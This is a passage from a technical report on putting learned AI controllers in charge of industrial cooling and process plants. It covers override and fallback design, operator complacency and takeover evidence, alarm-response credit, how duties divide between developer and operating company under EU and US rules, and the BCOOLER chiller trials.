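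Under direct control, the AI receives readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. It predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, picks the best combination that meets the safety constraints, and sends it to the data centre. This happens 288 times a day, so a person who took one minute to approve each combination would need almost five hours a day.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms.

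| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions that the AI isn't confident about |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action against limits set by staff, then again against the local control system's own limits |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud-based AI and the plant in contact, which should reveal a lost connection quickly |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for violations of the safety constraints |
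| Automatic failover | Puts the system in a neutral state after a violation |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the cooling when the AI is no longer in control |
| Human override | Lets staff take over at any time and overrules the AI |

Only the override needs a person to act at the time. Staff have most of their influence earlier, when they write the limits. Google also chose to keep the AI within a narrow operating range, even though this meant smaller savings.

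Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling, compared with the period before AI control, rose from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent. Gamble and Gao credit the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. But the seasons also changed, and Fuenffinger describes the AI learning to exploit winter weather. The 30 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 40 per cent from 2016, which was measured by switching the recommendations on and off.

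Such a controller can be hard to judge. During a tornado watch at a data centre in the Midwest, for example, the AI chose settings that staff found counterintuitive. According to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018), closer scrutiny showed that the settings were right for saving energy in those conditions. Rejecting them would have wasted energy, but operators who learn from such cases to trust odd settings may later let a bad one through.

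Google's experience is good evidence that approving every action is a burden and that direct control can save energy. It provides little evidence about takeovers, because Gamble and Gao don't report how often staff used the override or how well they ran the cooling afterwards.

### What an override needs

An override has to work even when the policy's computer has failed. The switch therefore belongs in the DCS or the field controller, where it selects whether the operator's or the policy's commands reach the valves. A stop request sent to the policy's own software could have no effect if that software has frozen. The operator's commands should take priority over the policy's but not over the interlocks. The British regulator HSE lists preventing manual and automatic actions that might start a hazard as one of the functions of plant control systems.

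The handover also has to be smooth. Suppose a policy holds a cooling valve 60 per cent open, and the backup is a PID controller without the derivative term:

u = K_P · e + I

Here K_P is 10 per cent per degree, the temperature is 1 degree above its setpoint (e = 1), and the accumulated correction I is still at 20 per cent from the last time the backup ran. At takeover the backup sets the valve to 10 + 20 = 30 per cent, suddenly closing it by half.

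Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer. While the backup waits, it keeps resetting its accumulated correction to

I = u_policy − K_P · e

which here is 60 − 10 = 50 per cent. The backup then starts at 60 per cent and adjusts the valve gradually. For a person taking over by hand, the manual setting should likewise start at the valve's current position.

A bumpless backup controller starts from the policy's last command, which is the wrong starting point if that command was a mistake. If the policy has just closed the valve to 5 per cent open, for example, the backup may take minutes to reopen it. Operators also need a control that moves the valve straight to a safe position.

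The display has to show whether the policy or an operator is in control, since when, and why control last switched. Otherwise an operator may change a setpoint without realising that the policy will change it back five minutes later. Or the policy may disengage overnight, and the next shift may assume that it is still running the plant. CISA and its partners recommend logging the AI's actions under a separate identity from those of people and other machines. The display could use the same identity to show when the policy is in control.

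The backup has to be working when operators take over. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) gives an example from the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. In five kinds of disturbance, basic control let the reactor pressure reach its trip limit every time. With two extra sets of conventional control loops switched on, the plant stayed within its limits. Alhazmi chose the disturbances to produce this contrast, so the result doesn't show how often the extra loops would make this difference. But staff often leave such loops in manual during routine operation, and they have little reason to notice this while a learned policy is running the plant well.

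Once a person has taken over, the policy should not resume control until a person hands it back. Before returning control, staff should know what went wrong, check that the plant is within the policy's tested range, and compare the policy's proposed actions with their own for a few cycles. If the policy uses its past actions as an input, engineers have to supply the actions that people actually took, or the policy will resume with incorrect information about the plant.

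### Watching a controller that rarely fails

Even a well-designed override depends on someone deciding to use it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, summarises one of the ironies: as automation becomes more reliable, people have to take over less often, but in harder situations and with less practice.

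Operators also check the controller less. Psychologists call it automation complacency when people monitor a system too rarely because they expect it to work. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews research that finds complacency more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but they still noticed fewer than people who did the task by hand. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and training does little to prevent it.

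Telling people to concentrate harder won't work for long. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review mainly about pilots, cites several studies in which people couldn't maintain effective attention for hours at a time.

People also take over more slowly when the automation does more of the work. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), participants managed simulated air traffic with software that sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft. Those with less automation resolved the missed conflicts faster.

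Most plant variables change slowly and have alarms, so control-room staff, unlike people watching a cockpit display or a radar screen, don't have to watch a number constantly to notice that it has become dangerous. Complacency probably matters most for faults that trigger no alarm, such as a sensor that slowly loses accuracy or a policy that gradually wears out a valve.

Operators alerted by an alarm may still lack the skill to take over. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, but give no measurements of how quickly this happens. At Yokkaichi, operators adjusted the valves about 96 times a day under manual control. Closed-loop operation removed nearly all of that practice, and operators hired later may never have had any.

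Switching the policy off regularly would let operators practise running the plant by hand. Suppose a plant has five crews and about 90 shifts a month. If each crew runs the plant by hand for one shift a month, the company gives up less than 6 per cent of the policy's savings. Some of those shifts could use the conventional backup instead, which would also show whether the backup still works.

### Alarm response in a simulated chemical plant

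The most relevant recent trial used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and gave them three faults to handle. In the first, automatic pressure control failed in a tank, and participants had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and its backup started slowly. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. Participants couldn't repair this fault from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a colleague in the plant fixed the fault.

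The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One had no special support, and each of the others had one more aid than the group before it. The table shows the chance of success estimated by a statistical model fitted to the results.

| Fault | No aids | Alarms ranked by priority | Ranked alarms and on-screen procedures | Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures and AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
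| Tank pressure control | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Nitrogen supply | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Reactor cooling, with alarm flood | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |

Participants handled the easy fault almost perfectly, but most groups usually failed in the alarm flood. Ranking the alarms produced a statistically significant drop in raw error rates there. AI advice made people faster on the first two faults but did not significantly improve performance on the third. A second model estimated success rates for the third fault at 31, 38, 43 and 45 per cent, with the AI group highest, so the trial doesn't show which combination of aids is best. Both models estimate a large chance of failure.

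An earlier analysis from the same research project suggests why advice may help less than expected. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared 47 people with and without AI advice on the same simulator. Those with advice reacted faster and reported a lower workload, but the detailed results show that they also scored lower on situational awareness, although the abstract reports an increase. Plant recovery was about the same in both groups. The comparison averages all three faults and gives no significance tests for these differences, so it is weaker evidence than the 2025 trial.

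Neither study reproduces a real takeover from a learned policy. Experienced staff would probably diagnose the faults better than students did. But each fault in the 2025 trial began one minute into the test, so no participant had spent months watching a screen on which nothing went wrong, which would make taking over harder. The trial can't show which of these differences has the larger effect.

The number of alarms was one of the best predictors of failure in both statistical models. A policy that controls many valves could set off many alarms when it fails, because many readings may leave their normal ranges at once. Engineers can prepare by grouping the alarms that follow a policy failure and showing the most urgent first.

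### How much credit alarm response gets

In layer-of-protection analysis, the usual failure rate for a person's response to an alarm is one time in ten. Bridges and colleagues allow this figure without further calculation only under four conditions:

- The person has at least 15 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and act.
- Written instructions say when to act and what to do.
- The response doesn't require several people.
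- The plant shows whether the action is working.

If a condition isn't met, engineers have to support the figure with a calculation or site data. Bridges and colleagues also want operators to have more than 5 minutes to respond if they can do everything from the control room, and more than 10 if someone has to go into the plant.

The formaldehyde trial shows why the conditions matter. In the alarm flood, participants had 18 minutes and written procedures, but the response involved a second person in the plant, so the usual failure rate of 10 per cent would not have applied automatically. The first model estimated a rate of 48 to 78 per cent. At that rate, with the other layers unchanged, accidents would be about five to eight times as frequent as an engineer using the usual figure would have calculated.

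Some companies give human response no credit at all. One reason, according to Process Improvement Institute (2011), the consultancy where Bridges works, is that human error is hard to measure at a particular site. If a company claims a risk reduction factor above 10 for operator response, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* requires the alarm and the person's response together to meet the standard for a safety instrumented system.

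Drills can measure how often operators fail to take over. By the rule of three, about 30 drills without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that operators fail less than one time in ten. If 20 operators each do one drill a year, that takes a year and a half. Showing a failure rate below one in a hundred would take about 300 such drills, or 15 years. Operators will also do better when they know a drill is coming than when they are surprised on a quiet night.

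Another rule from Bridges and colleagues is that engineers can't count on a person to correct an upset that the same person's mistake started, because tiredness or a misunderstanding may persist. In advisory operation, the control-room operator's approval is a check on each recommendation, but if the operator accepts a bad one and enters it, the analysis shouldn't give credit for that person's response to the resulting alarm.

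Taking over can also cause an accident. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) points out that a wrong or late response can trigger an incident, and that IEC 61511 requires safety designers to consider the person's role. Overruling a correct but strange-looking action may only waste energy at a data centre, but it could start a process upset at a reactor.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

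A "human in the loop" can approve each action, supervise the policy and take over when necessary, or set limits in advance that the control system enforces. Which of these roles the evidence supports depends on how fast the process runs.

| The person's job | What limits it | Where it is reasonable to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The time between actions | Actions about every 15 minutes or slower, mainly as a test stage |
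| Supervising and taking over | The time between the alarm and harm | More than 15 minutes, if the other conditions for alarm response are met; between 5 and 15 minutes, only with a supporting calculation or drills |
| Setting limits in advance | How well people choose the limits | Any speed at which automatic safeguards can enforce them |

Having operators approve each recommendation suits a new policy, as in the six-month advisory stage at Yokkaichi, but becomes less useful as the policy improves. Suppose a policy makes 288 recommendations a day and one a month is dangerous. An operator then sees about 8,600 good recommendations for each dangerous one. An operator who wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the good ones makes about 86 mistaken rejections for each dangerous recommendation, and most people would soon start approving everything.

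Supervision suits slow faults with clear alarms. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), a review, cites a study which found that automation may be better at handling failures when time is short, while people should take over in most other cases. A person can't take over in time when a process goes wrong in milliseconds. CISA and its partners warn that problems can escalate before staff notice them. This is a good reason to restrict active AI control in fast plants, where adding a supervisor wouldn't solve the problem.

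People can use their knowledge of the plant to set limits on the controller without having to react quickly. In Alhazmi's simulation, a language model supervised the plant but couldn't move valves directly. It could only change setpoints within fixed ranges, switch on prepared control loops or start approved procedures. Software checked most of its proposals by simulating the next six hours. The models tested stabilised almost every disturbance that had tripped basic control. But the checks relied on exact information about the plant's state and the disturbances under way, which no real plant could provide. Some failures also occurred because the software checked each move separately and didn't catch a series of moves that upset the liquid level in one vessel.

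The agencies' advice and Google's practice therefore differ less than they seem to. The agencies accept safety thresholds as a way to involve people when AI changes control logic, and Google's staff kept control of the limits when they stopped approving actions. For a slow plant with a tested backup, direct AI control within such limits is better supported than permanent human approval of every action. The company can still count on a person as one modest layer of protection, if that person has enough time to respond and practices regularly.

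### A trial that could settle it

Evidence is missing on how well experienced operators take over after months with a policy that works. A six-month trial could randomly assign crews to run the plant by hand, to only supervise the policy, or to supervise it but run the plant by hand for one shift a month. Each operator would then face an unannounced fault during an ordinary session on a training simulator. In some sessions, the policy should instead take a strange but correct action, to count needless takeovers.

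The trial would need about 62 people in each group, or 186 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in successful takeovers from 90 to 70 per cent. That means about ten plants if each has 20 control-room operators. The trial should include faults that leave 8 minutes to act and faults that leave 20, because the results may differ. If the supervisors did as well as the people with daily practice, fears about lost skill would look exaggerated. If the group with monthly practice did as well but the supervisors did not, companies would have a strong reason to pay for the monthly practice shifts. If the supervisors failed more than one time in ten even with 20 minutes to act, engineers should stop using the standard figure for alarm response at plants where a policy does the routine work.

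A single plant can test operator approval with less effort. During advisory operation, engineers could occasionally insert a wrong recommendation that the DCS would block if an operator accepted it. The share of these that operators accept would show how much protection their approval provides, and repeating the test each month would show whether that protection is declining.

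## How duties are divided between the developer and the operating company

The developer and the operating company each have only part of the knowledge needed to set a learned policy's limits and decide whether it is ready to run a plant. The developer knows what data it used for training, which conditions it tested and where the policy failed. If it supplies several plants, it also hears about problems at the other plants. The operating company knows which pipes are fouled, which alarms staff tend to ignore and how many people are on duty at night.

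A single temperature limit can depend on both. In the hypothetical reactor that trips at 100 degrees and heats up by 2 degrees a minute without cooling, a cap of 90 leaves a person the five minutes needed to respond, but only if the policy never overshoots its setpoint. Suppose the developer's tests show overshoots of up to 3 degrees. The highest safe setpoint is then

100 − 2 × 5 − 3 = 87 degrees

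The operating company supplies the first three numbers and the developer supplies the last. If a retrained version overshoots by 5 degrees, the limit falls to 85 even though the reactor hasn't changed. If the company cuts the night shift and the response takes seven minutes, the limit for the original version falls to 83, and the developer has no way of knowing this.

### Who usually does each task

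IEC 61511 lets the parties decide how to divide the work, so the table below combines practice at the plants described earlier with three texts. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners advises plant owners. The Process Safety Management standard from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, binds employers that handle large quantities of hazardous chemicals. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, mainly binds manufacturers of machines such as factory robots.

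| Task | Who usually does it | Who approves it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Operating company, with the developer explaining what the policy can do; for a robot, the manufacturer does the first one | Operating company | OSHA standard; European Union's Machinery Regulation |
| Operating limits | Operating company's engineers, using the developer's test results | Operating company | Google's practice, described by Gamble and Gao |
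| Simulator | Developer, using plant data | Operating company, if it relies on the results | DeepMind's practice for who builds it; inference for who approves it |
| Validation before delivery | Developer, ideally with a separate verification team | Operating company; an outside assessor for some robots | Imrie and colleagues; European Union's Machinery Regulation |
| Guard | Developer or integrator, using the operating company's knowledge of the plant | Operating company | Inference |
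| Site acceptance | Operating company | Operating company | CISA; Le Fil IA on Yokogawa's standard product |
| Monitoring | Operating company, which reviews the results with the developer | Operating company | CISA |
| Override | Developer or integrator builds the switch; control-room operators use it | Operating company | CISA; Gamble and Gao |
| Retraining | Developer | Operating company | OSHA standard for the approval |
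| Incident reports | Operating company investigates; developer warns its customers of faults | Operating company's management, before any report to a regulator | OSHA standard; CISA |

The operating company approves nearly everything because the hazard is on its site, but it depends on the developer for much of the information it needs to make those decisions well. At Google, one corporate group filled both roles, which made it easier to share information but removed the check that a separate customer can provide.

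### What operating companies should demand

CISA and its partners recommend that the contract require suppliers to describe every AI feature explicitly, list the software components and disclose where the models are hosted. The contract should also settle whether the supplier may train on the plant's data and whether the product can work without a constant internet connection.

For safety, the contract should also let the operating company switch off AI features under conditions specified in advance. This matters more as suppliers build AI into ordinary control equipment, because a company may buy a device for other reasons and find that it includes a learned controller. The contract should also require the supplier to notify customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately.

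Prompt notice of improper actions lets customers protect themselves against faults found at other plants. Suppose a policy has a fault that appears once in ten years at any one plant. If the developer has 50 similar customers, the fault appears at one of them about every ten weeks. Once notified, the other 49 can take precautions long before they would have encountered it themselves. The parties would have to define "improper" more precisely, for instance as any action that a guard blocked or that preceded a trip.

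The agencies advise testing outside the live plant first. A company that can't do this itself should ask what the supplier tested and whether the results depend on a particular operating system or communication protocol. The company should then set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. The guidance includes no numbers because they depend on the plant. For the three chillers in the earlier safety case, the DCS might switch to conventional control when the water reaches 12°C, when a reading is missing for 30 seconds, or when the outdoor temperature exceeds the tested maximum of 35°C.

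Staff also need to know how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails, and instructions that appear only in the supplier's manual are of little use to a night shift. The agencies want companies to add these steps to their existing safety procedures and incident plans.

All of this is voluntary, and a small buyer may not be able to get a large supplier to agree. The guidance lists BP, Cisco and four cybersecurity firms among its contributors, but no major automation vendor, so it gives little indication of which terms suppliers accept. Some buyers will also lack the staff to judge what they receive. The American Hospital Association suggests that hospitals use the guidance for equipment such as energy controls and ventilation (AHA, 2025), but few hospitals employ machine-learning engineers.

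### Process-safety law

Process-safety law places its main duties on the company that runs the plant, whoever wrote the software. In the EU, the Seveso III Directive (2012) covers sites with large amounts of dangerous substances. A company that runs such a site must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and be able to prove to the authorities that it has done so. Its safety management system must include procedures for planning changes.

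OSHA's standard gives more detail on what engineers call management of change. Before a company alters the technology, equipment or procedures of a covered process, it must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and which operating procedures need revision. It must also specify who can authorise the change, and inform and train affected staff before start-up.

The standard exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, so a technician can swap a worn valve for an identical one without a full review. A retrained policy doesn't fit this exemption easily, because its individual actions have no specification to satisfy. The standard predates learned control and doesn't cover this case, but the cautious reading is that every retraining counts as a change.

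### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and places most duties on the manufacturer. A factory robot clearly meets the regulation's definition of machinery. A whole distillation column fits it less well, although the pumps and compressors attached to the column are machines.

The manufacturer must assess the machine's hazards, including those it can foresee arising as the machine's behaviour evolves as intended. Faults in the control logic must not create a hazardous situation. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The manufacturer also sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its users may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

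Two general requirements address problems that manufacturers might otherwise leave to operating companies. Manufacturers must avoid designs that require long periods of concentrated monitoring, so they can't just assign someone to watch a policy all day. They must also ensure that a power failure doesn't lead to a hazardous situation, which is difficult with a humanoid that falls when its motors stop. Manufacturers that can't meet an objective with current technology must come as close to it as possible.

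Manufacturers can check compliance themselves for most machines, but safety functions that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated for the task. Draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026) describe the notified body's involvement as obligatory for the whole part of the list that includes these functions.

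The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a policy that developers freeze after training. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that it can, provided the system is designed to adapt its behaviour based on what it learned, even if all the learning took place before delivery. A narrower reading would cover only systems that keep learning in use. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that the European Commission has consulted interested parties and that the results are likely to affect the interpretation. It also reports that the Commission planned to publish its official guide in the last quarter of 2026 and had released draft chapters in October.

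On either reading, the category covers only learning that performs a safety function. If a learned policy plans a robot's movements while a conventional safety controller stops the robot near people, the category does not cover the policy. The rule therefore gives manufacturers a reason to keep safety functions independent of the learned policy.

An operating company can also become the manufacturer in law by making a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original manufacturer didn't foresee or plan and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Retraining a robot to move faster near people could meet this test. The company would then have to assess the robot again and declare on its sole responsibility that the robot complies.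 Retraining that the manufacturer planned from the start doesn't shift these duties to the operating company.

### The AI Act's duties and dates

The EU's AI Act (2024) calls the developer a "provider" and the operating company a "deployer". For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, test and document the system, make human oversight possible and monitor the system after sale. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and tell the provider if it appears dangerous.

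The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties and changed which systems they cover. It also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime, so the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards developed for the AI Act, according to the new wording reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

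| Where the AI is a safety component | Main law | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery, such as a factory robot | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027; further AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Other listed products that need outside assessment, such as some pressure equipment | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and critical digital infrastructure | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |

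Everything in the table depends on whether the AI counts as a "safety component". The European Union's 2026 amendments introduced the exemption for optimisation and automation mentioned earlier, but it doesn't cover a system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A developer therefore can't avoid the duties simply by selling its policy as an energy saver.

The amendments don't specify whether a policy's failure "would endanger" people when independent safeguards are in place. The shutdown system would normally intervene, but a policy that causes more upsets still makes accidents more likely. Only the operating company's hazard study can show how much risk the policy adds at a particular plant, yet the developer has to classify its product before selling it.

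A high-risk system already in use when the duties start is exempt from the Act unless its design later changes significantly or it is intended for use by public authorities. The exemption also covers new units of the same model. It gives companies a reason to install policies early and leave them unchanged, even when retraining would make the plant safer. The amendments don't specify when retraining counts as a significant design change.

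An operating company can also become a provider under the Act. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), this happens if a deployer substantially modifies or repurposes a supplier's system for a high-risk use. For example, a company might buy a policy that saves energy in an office building and use it to cool a reactor. The original provider must then hand over technical documents, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. It is exempt if it clearly specified that customers were not to turn its system into a high-risk one. Developers will probably include this condition in their terms of sale, so a buyer should check for it before planning a new use.

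The Act also requires a high-risk system's provider to have written agreements with the companies that supply its models, tools or components. This requirement doesn't cover agreements with deployers, so an operating company that is only a deployer has to negotiate its own contract for the information it needs.

### One retraining update, step by step

Suppose the learned policy for the three chillers has run for a year and the equipment has fouled. The policy now wastes energy, so the developer retrains it on the past year's data. The operating company opens a change request that records the reason, the new training data and what must stay the same, including the rule that two chillers always run.

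The developer tests first, updating the simulator to reflect the fouling and repeating the 60 simulated years. It then feeds a year of recorded readings to both versions and lists where their actions differ. They nearly agree in 97 per cent of hours, but on hot afternoons the new version sets the water to 11°C instead of 8°C to save energy. The new version stays below the 15°C limit throughout the simulation, so the developer reports a pass.

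The operating company's engineers find a problem with the same list. In the original chiller test, the water warmed by 3 degrees, so starting from 11°C it would reach 14°C. But there is more heat to remove on a hot afternoon, and a 5-degree rise would bring the water to 16°C. The developer couldn't have found this in its tests because its simulator included no chiller trips. The engineers cap the setpoint at 9°C in the DCS, which keeps the expected peak at 14°C.

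The company then runs the new version in shadow mode through a hot week, briefs every crew and updates the safety case. The manager responsible for the reactor signs the change. The old version stays installed so that staff can restore it quickly, with the same cap in place.

Three weeks later, the reactor trips on high temperature. Nobody is hurt, but the plant loses two days of production. OSHA's standard requires a company to start an investigation within 48 hours if an incident could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release. Who is at fault depends on what the investigators find.

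| Cause of the trip | Who is mainly at fault | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A shift engineer raised the 9°C cap without a review | Operating company | The DCS change log |
| The developer changed the units of one input, and its tests missed the error | Developer | Version records and test results |
| The outdoor temperature passed 35°C, which the developer had listed as untested, and the policy kept running | Operating company | Delivery documents and weather records |
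| The developer had seen the same fault at another plant and told nobody | Developer | The developer's own fault records |

In all four cases the regulator will probably question the operating company first, because it approved the change and runs the reactor. The last case is the hardest for the company to prove, since it can see the developer's records only if the contract or a court gives it access.

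### Liability after a trip or an accident

The contract determines who pays for lost production. Software suppliers often cap their liability, and the cap affects how carefully they test. Suppose an extra round of tests costs €50,000 and reduces the chance of a €5 million shutdown from 3 to 1 per cent. The tests save €100,000 on average, so they are worth doing. But if the contract caps the developer's liability at €500,000, the developer saves only €10,000 on average and has no financial reason to do them. The operating company can pay for the tests or negotiate a higher cap.

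Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024), people injured by a defective product, including workers, can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer is also liable for defects in updates under its control, but if someone else substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control, that party takes on the liability. The directive doesn't cover lost production or damage to property used only for business, so the operating company can't use it to recover those losses.

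All of these claims depend on records. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, machines must be able to keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines must also keep data on their safety decisions for one year. These records exist only to show authorities that the machine complies. The regulation doesn't give the operating company or an injured worker a right to see them, so the company should secure its own access by contract.

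An operating company should also ask its insurer in writing whether its plant insurance covers losses caused by a learned controller, and whether retraining counts as a change the company must report. Otherwise it may find out only after making a claim.

### How much each side should carry

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue that responsibility should stay with those who design, make and deploy a system, not with workers. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a person and leaves no record to show the driver why. They also criticise the wait until August 2028 for AI safeguards in machinery. This criticism is reasonable, but the wait leaves only a partial gap because the Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving machines start in January 2027.

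There are good reasons to put much of the burden on the developer. Only the developer can correct the training, and it can spread the cost of a test over all its customers. If 50 plants each spent €50,000 on the same test, they would spend €2.5 million in total on work the developer could do once. The developer also knows about failures that no single customer has seen.

A developer can't keep a customer's relief valves in working order or stop its staff from bypassing an interlock. If the developer had to pay for every accident, the operating company would have less reason to maintain those safeguards. The developer would also have to charge for risks it can't see or control. The operating company chose to connect the policy to a hazardous process and can always disconnect it.

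Dividing the duties therefore works better than making one side responsible for everything. Each duty fits best with the party that controls the relevant facts, so the developer should answer for its tests and warnings, and the operating company for its limits and safeguards. The handover is still a risk, because each side may assume that the other has understood something that it has not.

In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England and its vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The tank's level gauge had stuck during filling, and an independent switch that should have stopped the flow also failed. *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), the official investigators' report, explains that the switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The people who installed and operated the switch didn't fully understand this,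 and they left it disabled after a test.

Courts divided responsibility for the Buncefield accident, which involved no machine learning, among several companies. In 2010, they convicted the switch's supplier, the contractor that installed it, and three companies connected with running the depot. They fined the supplier and the contractor £1,000 each and the oil company Total £3.6 million, the largest fine. The supplier's duty to explain its product didn't relieve the depot's operators of their duty to check that the switch worked.

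A learned policy may depend on many conditions besides the padlock, such as a sensor staying calibrated or a chiller staying on. The developer can list these conditions at delivery, with a test for each, and the operating company can run the tests before accepting the policy. DEPLOY-RL's deployment contract covers part of this by specifying the conditions that a policy must handle. For the chillers, a useful test would be to disconnect the policy's computer during a night shift and see whether the crew on duty can restore conventional control without calling the developer.

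## How much effort assurance takes beside training the policy

People often claim that assuring a learned controller takes much more work than training it. Sculley and colleagues at Google made a version of this claim in 2015, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, when they argued that learning code makes up only a small fraction of a working machine-learning system. They were writing about code and upkeep rather than safety, and before AI directly controlled the cooling of Google's data centres.

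No company appears to have published a full account of the effort behind a learned controller, so the claim is hard to check. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 104 papers on heating and cooling control and recommended that future field studies pay more attention to costs and labour. Few projects get far enough to keep such records. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), an earlier review found that only 11 per cent of studies of learned building control had reached a real building.

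### What to count

Effort can mean staff time, calendar time, computing or money, and a task can take much of one and little of another. Six months of advisory operation require few extra staff hours if control-room operators are on duty anyway. An overnight training run takes many processor hours and almost no staff time.

The effort also depends on how often each task recurs. A team writes its learning algorithm once, but sets temperature limits at every site and repeats some tests after every retraining.

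One can count a task as assurance if the team would drop it if a bad action could do no harm, and as training if the team would still need it to get a policy that performs well. Many tasks serve both purposes, including many in the best-documented deployment.

### Two cooling plants without a simulator

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems, tested a learned policy called BCOOLER on two chilled-water plants. One cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

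BCOOLER worked much like the AI in Google's data centres, but had more equipment to control. It read 50 measurements and compared up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as the chillers' water temperature and the number of pumps. It usually picked the most efficient combination within its limits, but about 5 per cent of the time it tried a promising but less certain one to learn from the result.

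Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, so both operated under similar weather and demand. The team excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller while preparing the plants, so BCOOLER would probably have saved more compared with an untuned one.

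The team had no accurate simulator. They retrained BCOOLER daily on plant records and data from the days it had controlled the plant. This took little computing by current standards, because the model was ten copies of a small neural network and each month of data contained only about 10,000 examples. Ordinary hardware could probably do the retraining in minutes.

The policy was retrained every night, and each retraining restarted the count of failure-free hours. A day without failures could therefore show only that a version failed less than about once in eight hours. The safety case had to rest on parts of the system that didn't change every night, mainly the limits and the fallback, which people had to build.

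### Writing 83 limits

The building managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down all their rules as inequalities. With help from them and Trane, the team wrote 59 limits on BCOOLER's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. BCOOLER always had to obey the action limits. It could only predict whether a measurement would stay within its limit, and the managers tolerated small violations.

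Limits that are each reasonable can together leave no allowed action. Suppose one limit requires at least two pumps to run, another requires at least 60 litres per second from each running pump, and a third caps the total flow at 110 litres per second. Any two of these limits can be met together, but meeting the first two produces at least 120 litres per second, which breaks the third. A set of 59 limits has 1,711 pairs, and checking every pair would still miss this conflict.

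The team discovered conflicts between limits when BCOOLER failed to produce any action. They found other mistakes by comparing it with the rule-based controller, which sometimes took useful actions that BCOOLER's limits forbade. Software can detect conflicting limits, but someone who knows the plant has to decide which one to relax. Luo and colleagues call this work time-consuming and necessary, but don't say how many hours it took.

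The rule-based controller ran the plant by default and served as the fallback. BCOOLER could take over only after staff flipped a switch in the building management system. Control returned automatically to the rule-based controller if BCOOLER violated a limit by more than the tolerated amount or couldn't produce an action. The developers and Trane could also remove BCOOLER from control whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

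### Testing what the model had learned

In the plant records, the rule-based controller had nearly always chosen the same settings, so a network could predict energy use accurately from the weather and the load alone. Such a network does well on a standard accuracy test but can't be used to tell good settings from bad ones.

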